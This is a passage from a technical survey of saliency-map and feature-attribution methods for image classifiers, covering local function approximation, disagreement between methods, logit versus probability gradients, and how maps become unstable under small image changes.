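For Integrated Gradients, suppose each feature has its own scale factor ξ_i. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to ξ_i is x_i times the ordinary slope at the scaled image. The best-matching weight is the average of this quantity. If all the factors are equal and run from 0 to 1, that average is the Integrated Gradients score with a zero baseline. If the factors vary independently, the average covers a box of images instead of a line, so the scores can differ. For x1^100·x2 at (1, 1), independent factors give scores of about (0.50,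 0.01), while Integrated Gradients gives (0.99, 0.01).

Some other methods fit the scheme less well. Occlusion's linear model predicts the drop in the score rather than the score itself, and each weight has to match only one drop, so the fit is always perfect, however nonlinear the function is. Han and colleagues also say that fitting a model with on/off inputs to a function of continuous values isn't true function approximation. LIME and KernelSHAP do this with photographs. They approximate how the score depends on the mask, which is a different function from the one that maps pixel values to scores.

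### Model recovery

If a classifier were linear, with f(x) = w·x, a good linear approximation should return w. Han and colleagues call this model recovery and propose it as a guide for choosing a method. The three methods that add noise return w, while the other five return each weight multiplied by its input, w_i·x_i. For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input.

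This test is based on the assumption that an explanation should report sensitivities. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same linear case. They expect an ideal method to return scores proportional to w_i·x_i, and consider the plain gradient unsuitable for attributing a feature's effect. Testing a linear model can't settle whether an explanation should report sensitivity or contribution. Returning w_i·x_i loses little information, since anyone who has the input can recover w_i by dividing by x_i wherever it isn't zero.

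A stronger objection to on/off noise is that it samples each feature at only two values. Take f(x1) = sin(π·x1) at x1 = 1. The function outputs 0 whether the feature is visible or hidden (set to 0), so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all give the feature an attribution of zero. But the slope at x1 = 1 is −π, so the function is quite sensitive to the feature there.

### The no free lunch theorem

A linear model that fits a curved function in one neighbourhood will generally fail in another. Han and colleagues state this as a no free lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of the image, then the image has another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

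The proof is short:

1. Find the input x_bad where g* has its largest loss.
2. Take the straight line from the image to x_bad as the new neighbourhood.
3. This line contains x_bad, so the largest loss on it equals the largest loss of g* anywhere. That can't be smaller than d(f, G), which is the best any linear model can do.

The brightness curve g(t) = 2t − t² is a simple example. Its tangent at t = 0.5 fits well only for small changes. Even the best straight line over the range from 0 to 1 is off by 0.125 somewhere, so the theorem guarantees a neighbourhood in which the tangent is off by at least that much. The interval from 0.5 to 1 is one such neighbourhood, because the tangent is off by 0.25 at t = 1.

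The theorem is correct but weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where the explanation fails is a line to a point chosen to make it fail, and for an image classifier that point may look nothing like a photograph. The theorem only requires the largest loss on that line to be high, so g* could still fit nearly every other image there. It also applies to one fitted model rather than to a method. Someone who needs an explanation for a wider neighbourhood can rerun LIME with a larger σ and get a different linear model. *Position* (2026) cites a no free lunch theorem as implying that the choice of method inevitably introduces bias, which goes beyond what this theorem proves. This theorem does show that it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation of a nonlinear function without specifying the neighbourhood.

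*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation teaches a user about the function beyond the prediction itself. Common explanations aren't informative if the user assumes little or nothing about the function, because too many different functions remain possible. They become informative if the user can assume that the function is simple or robust. Bilodeau and others proved a stronger negative theorem on what attributions reveal about the model's response to changed features.

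### Experiments on tables of numbers

Han and colleagues tested their theory on two non-image datasets. One was used to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, and the other to predict from 24 features whether a borrower would avoid falling badly behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 test points.

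The attributions from standard software closely matched those from the corresponding linear fits. The researchers also altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best at telling important features from unimportant ones. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

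Han and colleagues present this result as illustrating the no free lunch theorem, but a purely linear model would produce the same pattern. Setting feature i to zero changes w·x by w_i·x_i, while adding noise changes it by w_i times the noise, so each method does best on the test that matches its own scores. The theorem places no constraint on linear models, because d(f, G) is zero for them. The networks may not have been much more complex than a linear model. On the credit data, all three were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression. The experiment is good evidence that an evaluation can favour a method by using the same kind of perturbation as that method, but weak evidence about how much the neighbourhood matters for a sharply curved image classifier.

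### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. But methods that measure different things can also rank features differently, as the toy score shows.

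Krishna and colleagues then measured how much the methods disagree. On models with seven features describing criminal defendants, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. This fits the theory well, because the same split separates methods that return w_i from methods that return w_i·x_i.

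They explained the predictions of ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

Neither number is easy to interpret. LIME and KernelSHAP both used on/off masks to score the object outlines that come with the dataset, usually only a handful per photograph, so their high agreement isn't surprising. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked every pixel, but only Integrated Gradients multiplies its slopes by the pixel values. Programs usually subtract an average colour before running a ResNet, which makes roughly half of those values negative. If the rankings keep the signs, the multiplication alone could bring the correlation close to zero, even for a linear classifier, where both methods have the same slopes.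 The 0.001 therefore doesn't show that either map is wrong.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about a better match with intuition. A match with intuition is evidence of plausibility, and a method's theory and recency don't depend on the model being explained.

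Koenen and Wright argue that most disagreement comes from how methods measure effects, not from how good the methods are. They trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise. For X2, which averages 2, the gradient was close to 1 in every case, while gradient times input averaged about 2. Integrated Gradients, with average feature values as the baseline, gave scores centred near zero. All three sensibly describe the same straight-line effect. Sarpong and Commey propose a rule that follows from this: a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of a missing feature.

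Later studies of images also find that agreement depends on what researchers compare. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared two perturbation methods, HSIC and RISE. The brightest point of the HSIC map nearly always fell in a high-scoring region of the RISE map, with median scores of 0.89 to 0.95 across models, but this is little evidence about whether the rest of the maps agree. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined maps for many photographs by object part, and found that six methods largely agreed on which parts of a chihuahua mattered to a VGG16 network. Averaging over parts and photographs removes much of the pixel-level disagreement, along with the details specific to each prediction.

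The choice of method can still change a study's conclusions. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) used saliency maps to score computer-generated images. The scores correlated strongly with human judgements when the maps came from SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, but not when they came from the Grad-CAM family. The paper suggests that those maps were too coarse, and they did seem effective on CIFAR-10's tiny images.

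Maps made with the same method can also differ between models. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found only moderate correlations between Grad-CAM maps from different architectures that judged whether images were authentic. Because the method was the same, these differences could accurately reflect differences between the networks.

Some researchers try to reduce disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training objective. This could help if it makes the function simpler, but the explanations then describe a different model, and they can all be misleading even when they agree. *GRANITE* (2026) keeps the model fixed and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations already agree. It traces disagreement to how methods hide features and how they treat interactions,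 such as the product term in the toy score.

### Grad-CAM

Some of the most widely used methods fall outside local function approximation. Grad-CAM doesn't explain the score as a function of pixels. It uses the activations of an inner layer, usually the last convolutional one, where each channel is a small grid of values showing how strongly the network detects some pattern at each position. The method has four steps:

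1. Run the network and keep the activations A^k of every channel k.
2. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to each activation, and average the slopes over each channel's grid. This gives one weight per channel, α_k = (1/HW)·Σ ∂z_c/∂A^k_uv, where the grid has H rows and W columns.
3. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero: max(0, Σ α_k·A^k).
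4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The averaging in step 2 can hide evidence against a class. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two positions, with slopes of 3 and −1. The average slope is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 1. Multiplying each activation by its own slope, as a variant called HiResCAM does, would give 3 and −1, which shows that raising the second activation lowers the class score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaging as an assumption that a channel matters equally everywhere, and proves that it approximates the slopes no better than the best pattern estimated from the slopes themselves.

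Averaging the slopes loses nothing in some networks, such as ResNet-50, which ends by averaging each channel over the grid and taking a weighted sum, so all the slopes within a channel are equal. Before negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM scores for these networks add up to the logit minus its bias. The scores describe the network's final step exactly, but not the
contributions of individual pixels, because each grid cell can depend on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers on the heatmap. The rescaling in step 4 also hides the size of the scores, so weak evidence for one class can look as bright as strong evidence for another.

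Detail is also limited by the grid of the layer used. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-by-224 photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined maps from several layers and measured how often the brightest point fell on the target object. Combining layers raised this rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. Like the competition that Simonyan and colleagues entered, this test scores maps on how well they mark the object.

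Vision transformers have no direct equivalent of the last convolutional layer, so a developer applying Grad-CAM to them must also choose a layer, a stage of the calculation within it, and which slopes to use as weights. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible maps for a single ViT-B/16 network and image. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Without more detail, a reader can't tell which of the possible maps such a paper shows, and the researchers could have picked the most convincing one.

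### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to break a prediction down into contributions from single pixels. If unit i sends the amount z_ij to unit j in the next layer, the basic rule gives unit i the relevance

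R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj)·R_j.

Each unit distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

The rule is unstable when inputs nearly cancel. A unit with relevance 1 that received 3 and −2.9 passes back 30 and −29. The ε-rule fixes this by moving the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the inputs get 15 and −14.5, which add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance disappears. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and one setting drops the negative ones. Developers often mix rules, so two LRP maps can follow quite different ones. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation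 methods*, which examined microscope images of tissue, used the ε-rule for the last layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backward through the network. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. For min(x1, 1) with a reference of 0, the output rises by 1 as x1 rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the feature's contribution is 2·(1/2) = 1. DeepLIFT thus gives x1 a nonzero contribution even though the term is saturated at x1 = 2. It also satisfies completeness and needs only one backward pass.

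For a single unit, this multiplier is the average slope between the reference and the input, as in Integrated Gradients. In a deep network, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of the layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network, which is itself a product of the layers' slopes. The two calculations generally give different results, but Koenen and Wright report that the methods behave very similarly in practice.

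Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without biases, basic LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference give the same scores as gradient times input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does too, because scaling the image towards zero switches no units on or off, so the gradient stays constant along that path. How these four methods differ in ordinary ReLU networks therefore depends on the biases, which also make saturation possible.

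Han and colleagues exclude LRP and DeepLIFT because both violate implementation invariance, meaning they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They group Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation with methods whose attributions don't depend on the model. That seems too strong for Grad-CAM, which computes its weights from the model's gradients. A better reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that it describes an inner layer instead of the function from pixels to class scores.

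### Did the designers share this goal?

For most of these methods, the common goal of local function approximation is a later interpretation. It was LIME's stated goal, and Han and colleagues credit LIME with introducing the idea. Simonyan and colleagues also justified their saliency map as a linear approximation. But SmoothGrad was introduced to make gradient maps less noisy, Integrated Gradients was derived from a set of axioms, and KernelSHAP is based on a theory of fair division. *Grad-CAM* (2016) aimed for a coarse map of the important regions and tested whether it helped people judge how far to trust a network.

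Methods that average gradients all minimise a gradient-matching loss, but this doesn't show that they share one goal. The average of any set of vectors is the single vector with the smallest mean squared distance from them, so averaging gradients minimises this loss even if the linear model fits very badly.

The interpretation is still useful because it lets developers measure the fitting error for all these methods, not just LIME. Han and colleagues recommend measuring it on altered copies that were not used in the fit, as is standard when training other models. They knew of no LIME software that did so, so LIME's maps may overfit a small sample of masks.

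## Is there a stable local shape to recover?

Someone has to choose the prediction function before measuring how well a simple model fits it. For any class, a developer can explain the logit, the probability, or the difference between two logits. These functions have different slopes, and the classifier's predictions don't determine the slopes of the logit.

### Logits, probabilities and differences

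With two classes, softmax gives

p_horse = exp(z_horse) / [exp(z_horse) + exp(z_dog)].

Adding any function of the image, t(x), to both logits leaves the prediction for every image unchanged. Each exponential gains a factor exp(t), which cancels, so the probability depends only on the difference z_horse − z_dog. However, the gradient of each logit changes by ∇t.

Let the toy score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 be the "horse" logit, and let the "dog" logit be x2. At (2, 1) the logits are 2 and 1, the probability of "horse" is 0.73, and the "horse" logit has slopes (0.5, 1). Adding 3·x1 to both logits raises them to 8 and 7. The probability is still 0.73, but the "horse" logit now has slopes (3.5, 1), so the ranking of the two features reverses. The difference between the logits has slopes (0.5, 0) both before and after the addition.

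The same cancellation works for any number of classes. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) showed it in VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM maps of the logits changed drastically, while the network's outputs and the Grad-CAM maps of the probabilities stayed the same.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour explaining probabilities. Training usually minimises −log p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of the correct class c. The gradient of p_c therefore captures a pixel's whole effect on the training loss, whereas the gradient of the logit z_c leaves out the pixel's effect on the competing logits.

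The drawback is that probability gradients fade as the classifier becomes confident. By the chain rule,

∇p_c = p_c · Σ p_k · (∇z_c − ∇z_k),

where the sum runs over the other classes k. With two classes, the factor in front of the difference is 0.25 when both are equally likely, but only 0.001 when one has a probability of 0.999. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the same formula for Grad-CAM maps before the step that removes negative values. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted the dog, a boxer. The probability map did not, because it subtracts the maps of competing classes. But when the network was more than 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ certain of "axolotl", the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Rescaling a heatmap normally hides a small common factor, but a factor this small disappears in the computer's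 rounding.

Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This stops the map from vanishing, but adding t to every logit also changes the sum, so the original ambiguity returns. The log-probability alone avoids the ambiguity, but its gradient is ∇p_c divided by the single number p_c, so a plain gradient map gives the same heatmap as the probability after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas found visible differences for a version of Grad-CAM that adds up gradients along a path, as expected, since p_c changes along the path.

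Experiments don't settle whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods such as Integrated Gradients. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and its relatives do better on probabilities and path methods do better on logits.

The difference between two logits seems the best default for a question like "why horse rather than dog?", because t cancels and the gradient doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. However, someone has to choose the competing class, and a model with 1,000 classes offers 999 candidates. Subtracting the average of all the logits also removes t, without requiring that choice. Single logits may still be informative in practice, because the identity proves only that the shared term t could be anything, not that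 ordinary training makes it large.

### Logits as a model of the images

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, interpret the shared term t by treating exp(z_c(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and label c. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Every classifier therefore contains an implicit density model of the images in each class, and the gradient of the "horse" logit points towards images that are more typical of horses under that model. Adding t changes which images are likely under this model without changing how the classifier labels them.

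Training rewards correct labels, so it does not force the implicit density to match that of real photographs. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often outline recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that these gradient maps are readable because the implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a training penalty that pulls the logit gradients towards those of the data's true log-density. Another used a penalty that pushes the two apart, and a third penalised large gradients. To judge each version's implicit density, they started from random images, followed the gradient uphill for one class, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the result as that class.

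| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on steep slopes | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The score-matched and slope-penalised networks also had the clearest gradient maps, and the network trained in the opposite direction had the noisiest. This supports a link between the implicit density and readable maps, but smoothness may explain much of it, because the slope penalty produced the most recognisable images even though it wasn't designed to match any density. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which counts against the idea that its density resembles that of the data.

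Srinivas and Fleuret could better identify pixels that the ordinary network could do without by using gradients from the score-matched and slope-penalised networks than by using the ordinary network's own gradients. They count this in favour of those gradients. But another network's gradient can't describe the ordinary network's slopes more accurately than its own gradient does. More likely, the smoother maps marked the object better, which helps in a test that replaces whole pixels.

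Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. Using probabilities or the training loss instead removes the ambiguity about t but doesn't guarantee stable slopes. They point out that adding a ripple ε·sin(m·x) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but changes each slope by up to m·ε, which can be arbitrarily large. Two classifiers can therefore agree almost perfectly on every image and still have very different gradients.

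### Similar images with different maps

A single classifier can produce very different saliency maps for two images that look almost identical. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made barely visible changes to 512 ImageNet photographs. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, gave the changed images the same labels with about the same confidence, but the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps changed greatly. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

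Those changes were chosen to disturb the maps, but random noise disturbed them too. When the researchers moved every pixel value up or down by 8 gray levels at random, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The maps did keep some information, since chance would give about 2% for an image with 50,000 pixels and their overall shape changed little. A change of 8 gray levels is also at least 50 times the median distance over which Szymkowiak and colleagues found the linear prediction to hold for ordinary classifiers, so it would be surprising if the slopes had stayed the same.

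Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that such changes can also make a map look a chosen way. They slightly altered photographs so that, for VGG-16 and six attribution methods, the maps closely resembled those of unrelated pictures. An altered photograph of a dog, for example, had a map like that of a cat picture. The labels stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

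### Curvature

If an image changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately H·δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the number of pixels also matters, since thousands of individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the gradient.

A saliency map can change while the classifier's output stays fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues explain this using the surface formed by all images with the same output, which is like a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient without changing the output.

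The function f(x1, x2) = x1² + x2² is constant on circles around the origin. Moving from (r, 0) to (0, r) along a circle of radius r leaves the output at r², but the gradient turns from the direction of x1 to the direction of x2. A saliency map would therefore give all the importance to the first feature at the start and to the second at the end. The distance travelled is πr/2, so the two images can be closer together when the curve is tighter. For r = 1 the distance is 1.57, and for r = 0.01 it is only 0.0157.

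Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are nearby images with the same output, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface in that region, and d is the distance along the surface. For the circle, the left side is √2 ≈ 1.41 and the right side is π/2 ≈ 1.57. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding surface, so the map can change even more between them.

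An ordinary ReLU network has corners, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)), but only when computing the explanation. Softplus is a rounded ReLU. Reducing β makes it rounder and lowers the bound proportionally. As a unit's input rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

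With β around 1, this smoothing recovered the original maps from the altered photographs. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. The researchers prove that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if SmoothGrad's noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution.

The smoothed map is stable partly because it describes a different function. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks with rounded units from the start. Here, the network was trained with sharp units that were rounded afterward, so its predictions may have changed.

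### Is the map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient maps are correct for both images. Each map shows the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and the maps differ because the network's slopes differ. A method that returned the same slopes for both images would be wrong about at least one of them.

This defence works if the map is meant to describe only an infinitesimal neighbourhood, but not if it is meant to describe one that contains both images, because one set of slopes can't be right throughout that larger neighbourhood. A doctor looking at a highlighted area in a scan probably expects it to remain important if the hospital saves the scan again with slightly different compression, but even an accurately computed gradient doesn't guarantee this.

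### Stability under ordinary changes

In everyday use, photographs are more likely to be compressed or have their brightness changed than to be altered in a carefully chosen way. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measured how maps respond to five such everyday changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They tested four attribution methods on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes).

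The suite compares two maps only if the network's top class is the same for both images, which is sensible because a map should change when the prediction changes. It then computes three measures, each with a maximum of 1: the structural similarity of the maps, the rank correlation of all the scores, and the overlap of the 100 highest scores (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). The overall score averages the three, after rescaling the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. The table gives the ImageNet results, with the rank correlation on its usual scale, where 0 means no relationship.

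| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

For Integrated Gradients, an overlap of 0.06 means that only about 11 of the 100 highest scores stayed in the top 100. Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every combination of network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute this to its coarse grid, which absorbs small changes, so Grad-CAM's stability comes partly from showing less detail. On ResNet-50, for example, a 20-pixel shift moves the object by less than one grid cell.

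The researchers also conclude that rotations and shifts disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise do, with overall scores of 0.497 and 0.557. This is hard to accept as a fact about explanations, because the suite compares the map of a rotated photograph with the original map without rotating it back. A perfect map would lose points because it would turn with the object.

The figures for preserved predictions also conflict. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3% of pairs, but the highest rates listed for the five changes average only about 41%, so the two sets of figures can't cover the same tests. For COCO, the researchers gave each network a new, untrained output layer, so those maps explain essentially arbitrary classes. The ImageNet scores are the most informative, but they measure only consistency. As Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge, a method that always highlighted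 the same irrelevant pixels would be perfectly stable.

### Training a smoother classifier

If the instability comes from the function, a developer can try to train a smoother one. In adversarial training, the network learns from images slightly altered to cause as much error as possible. To do well, it has to keep its output nearly constant around each training image. By the late 2010s, researchers had noticed that these networks' gradient maps look cleaner and follow objects more closely.

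In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether steep slopes mark the pixels that carry information about the class. They ranked each image's pixels by slope, trained one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked, and compared the two networks' accuracy. When the slopes came from ordinary networks, the lowest-ranked pixels were sometimes more useful than the highest-ranked. When they came from adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels were fairly consistently more useful.

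Shah and colleagues then built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten digit, which determines the class, placed at random above or below a fixed pattern that carries no information about the class. The gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 highlighted both blocks, while those of an adversarially trained one highlighted only the digit. They call the first result feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that this happens in a simplified version of the dataset, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

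Feature leakage is a failure if the map is supposed to show which pixels determine the class of this image, but a map with leakage may still show the slopes correctly. A network that has learned to look for digits in both blocks may well respond to a faint stroke added to the empty one, and a sensitivity map should show that.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. These are their results for gradient maps on CIFAR-10, except that the trust ratings also cover Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

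| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Concentration on few pixels (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Change in map relative to change in logits (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness score from removing pixels | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
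| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise, and smoothing the feature maps increased that stability further. But the saliency maps changed more relative to the change in the logits, and even with smoothing, the adversarially trained networks did worse on this measure than ordinary ones on all three datasets. The measure may be somewhat unfair to them, because if training makes the logits change very little, the ratio can rise even when the maps are more stable.

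The gains in faithfulness were small and uneven. On ImageNette, the score for gradient maps stayed at 0.13 after adversarial training and rose to 0.19 with smoothing. On Fashion-MNIST, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.32 to 0.31 after adversarial training and to 0.28 with smoothing. Comparing these scores across networks is also risky, because the networks may respond differently to missing pixels.

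The effect on people was much larger. The 65 graduate students in the study rated their trust about one point higher for adversarially trained networks, even though these were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The smoothed version was chosen as the most comprehensible by 58% of the students, compared with 15% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training clearly makes maps more plausible, but whether it makes them more faithful depends on the dataset and the attribution method. It also cut accuracy on ImageNette from 96.3% to 70.8%.

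### Slopes along the set of natural images

Many researchers believe that natural images lie close to a curved surface, called the data manifold, that is much smaller than the space of all images containing it. Some small changes to an image, such as thickening a pen stroke, keep it on this surface, while others, such as adding random speckle, move it off. The directions of change that stay on the surface make up its tangent space at that image.

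Suppose that x2 equals x1 in every natural image. The functions x1, x2 and 5·x1 − 4·x2 then agree on all natural images, so training data can't distinguish between them, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows more generally that a function's values on the manifold of natural images don't constrain its slopes perpendicular to the manifold at all. Projecting each of the three gradients onto the direction in which both features change equally gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the part of the gradient that natural images determine.

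Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in the tangent space of the image manifold. They measure this by dividing the length of the attribution's projection onto that space by its full length. For 32-by-32 images of digits on a 10-dimensional manifold, a random vector scores about 0.1. The average was 0.31 for the gradient of an ordinary network, 0.40 for gradient times input, and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network. The last result may explain why adversarial training makes maps more readable.

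Measuring the tangent space requires knowing the manifold, which is unknown for photographs. Bordt and colleagues replaced the original datasets with the outputs of autoencoders, networks that compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. For the digits, the manifold is then known exactly, because the autoencoder generated every image. Realistic photographs need so many numbers to represent them that the estimated manifold fills almost the whole space, so even a random vector scores close to 1.

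The evidence that these maps are more explanatory is also weak. In a user study, participants judged the tangent part of an attribution to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the perpendicular part. But the researchers hadn't told participants that the pictures were explanations, so the study measured appearance. In a test that retrained networks on images with pixels removed, ranking pixels by the tangent space alone did better on digits than all four attribution methods, even though this ranking doesn't use the classifier.

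Projection can also hide real behaviour. The function 5·x1 − 4·x2 responds strongly if x1 changes alone, but the projected map, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't show this. That may not matter to someone who cares only about natural images, but someone worried about altered images would miss the weakness they were looking for. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no errors on natural images can have almost half its gradients perpendicular to the manifold. When they trained a network on the digits, its gradients quickly moved towards the tangent space and then drifted away as it fitted the labels more closely.

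Bordt and colleagues present alignment with the manifold as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation. A random vector from the tangent space looks structured but is unrelated to the classifier, so they also require an attribution to depend on the model.

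## Why must an explanation change when the model changes?

Suppose a developer erases everything a network has learned, runs the same attribution method on the same photograph and gets the same map. That map can't contain information about what the network had learned, though it may still describe the photograph. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, yet its output for a photograph of a bird can look like a good explanation of the label "bird".

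A saliency map need not change every time the weights do. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer rearranges the weights, but the network still computes the same function. Adding a constant to the score changes the function but none of its slopes, so a gradient map should stay the same. Replacing all the learned weights with random ones, however, produces a function almost unrelated to the old one, so the map should change.

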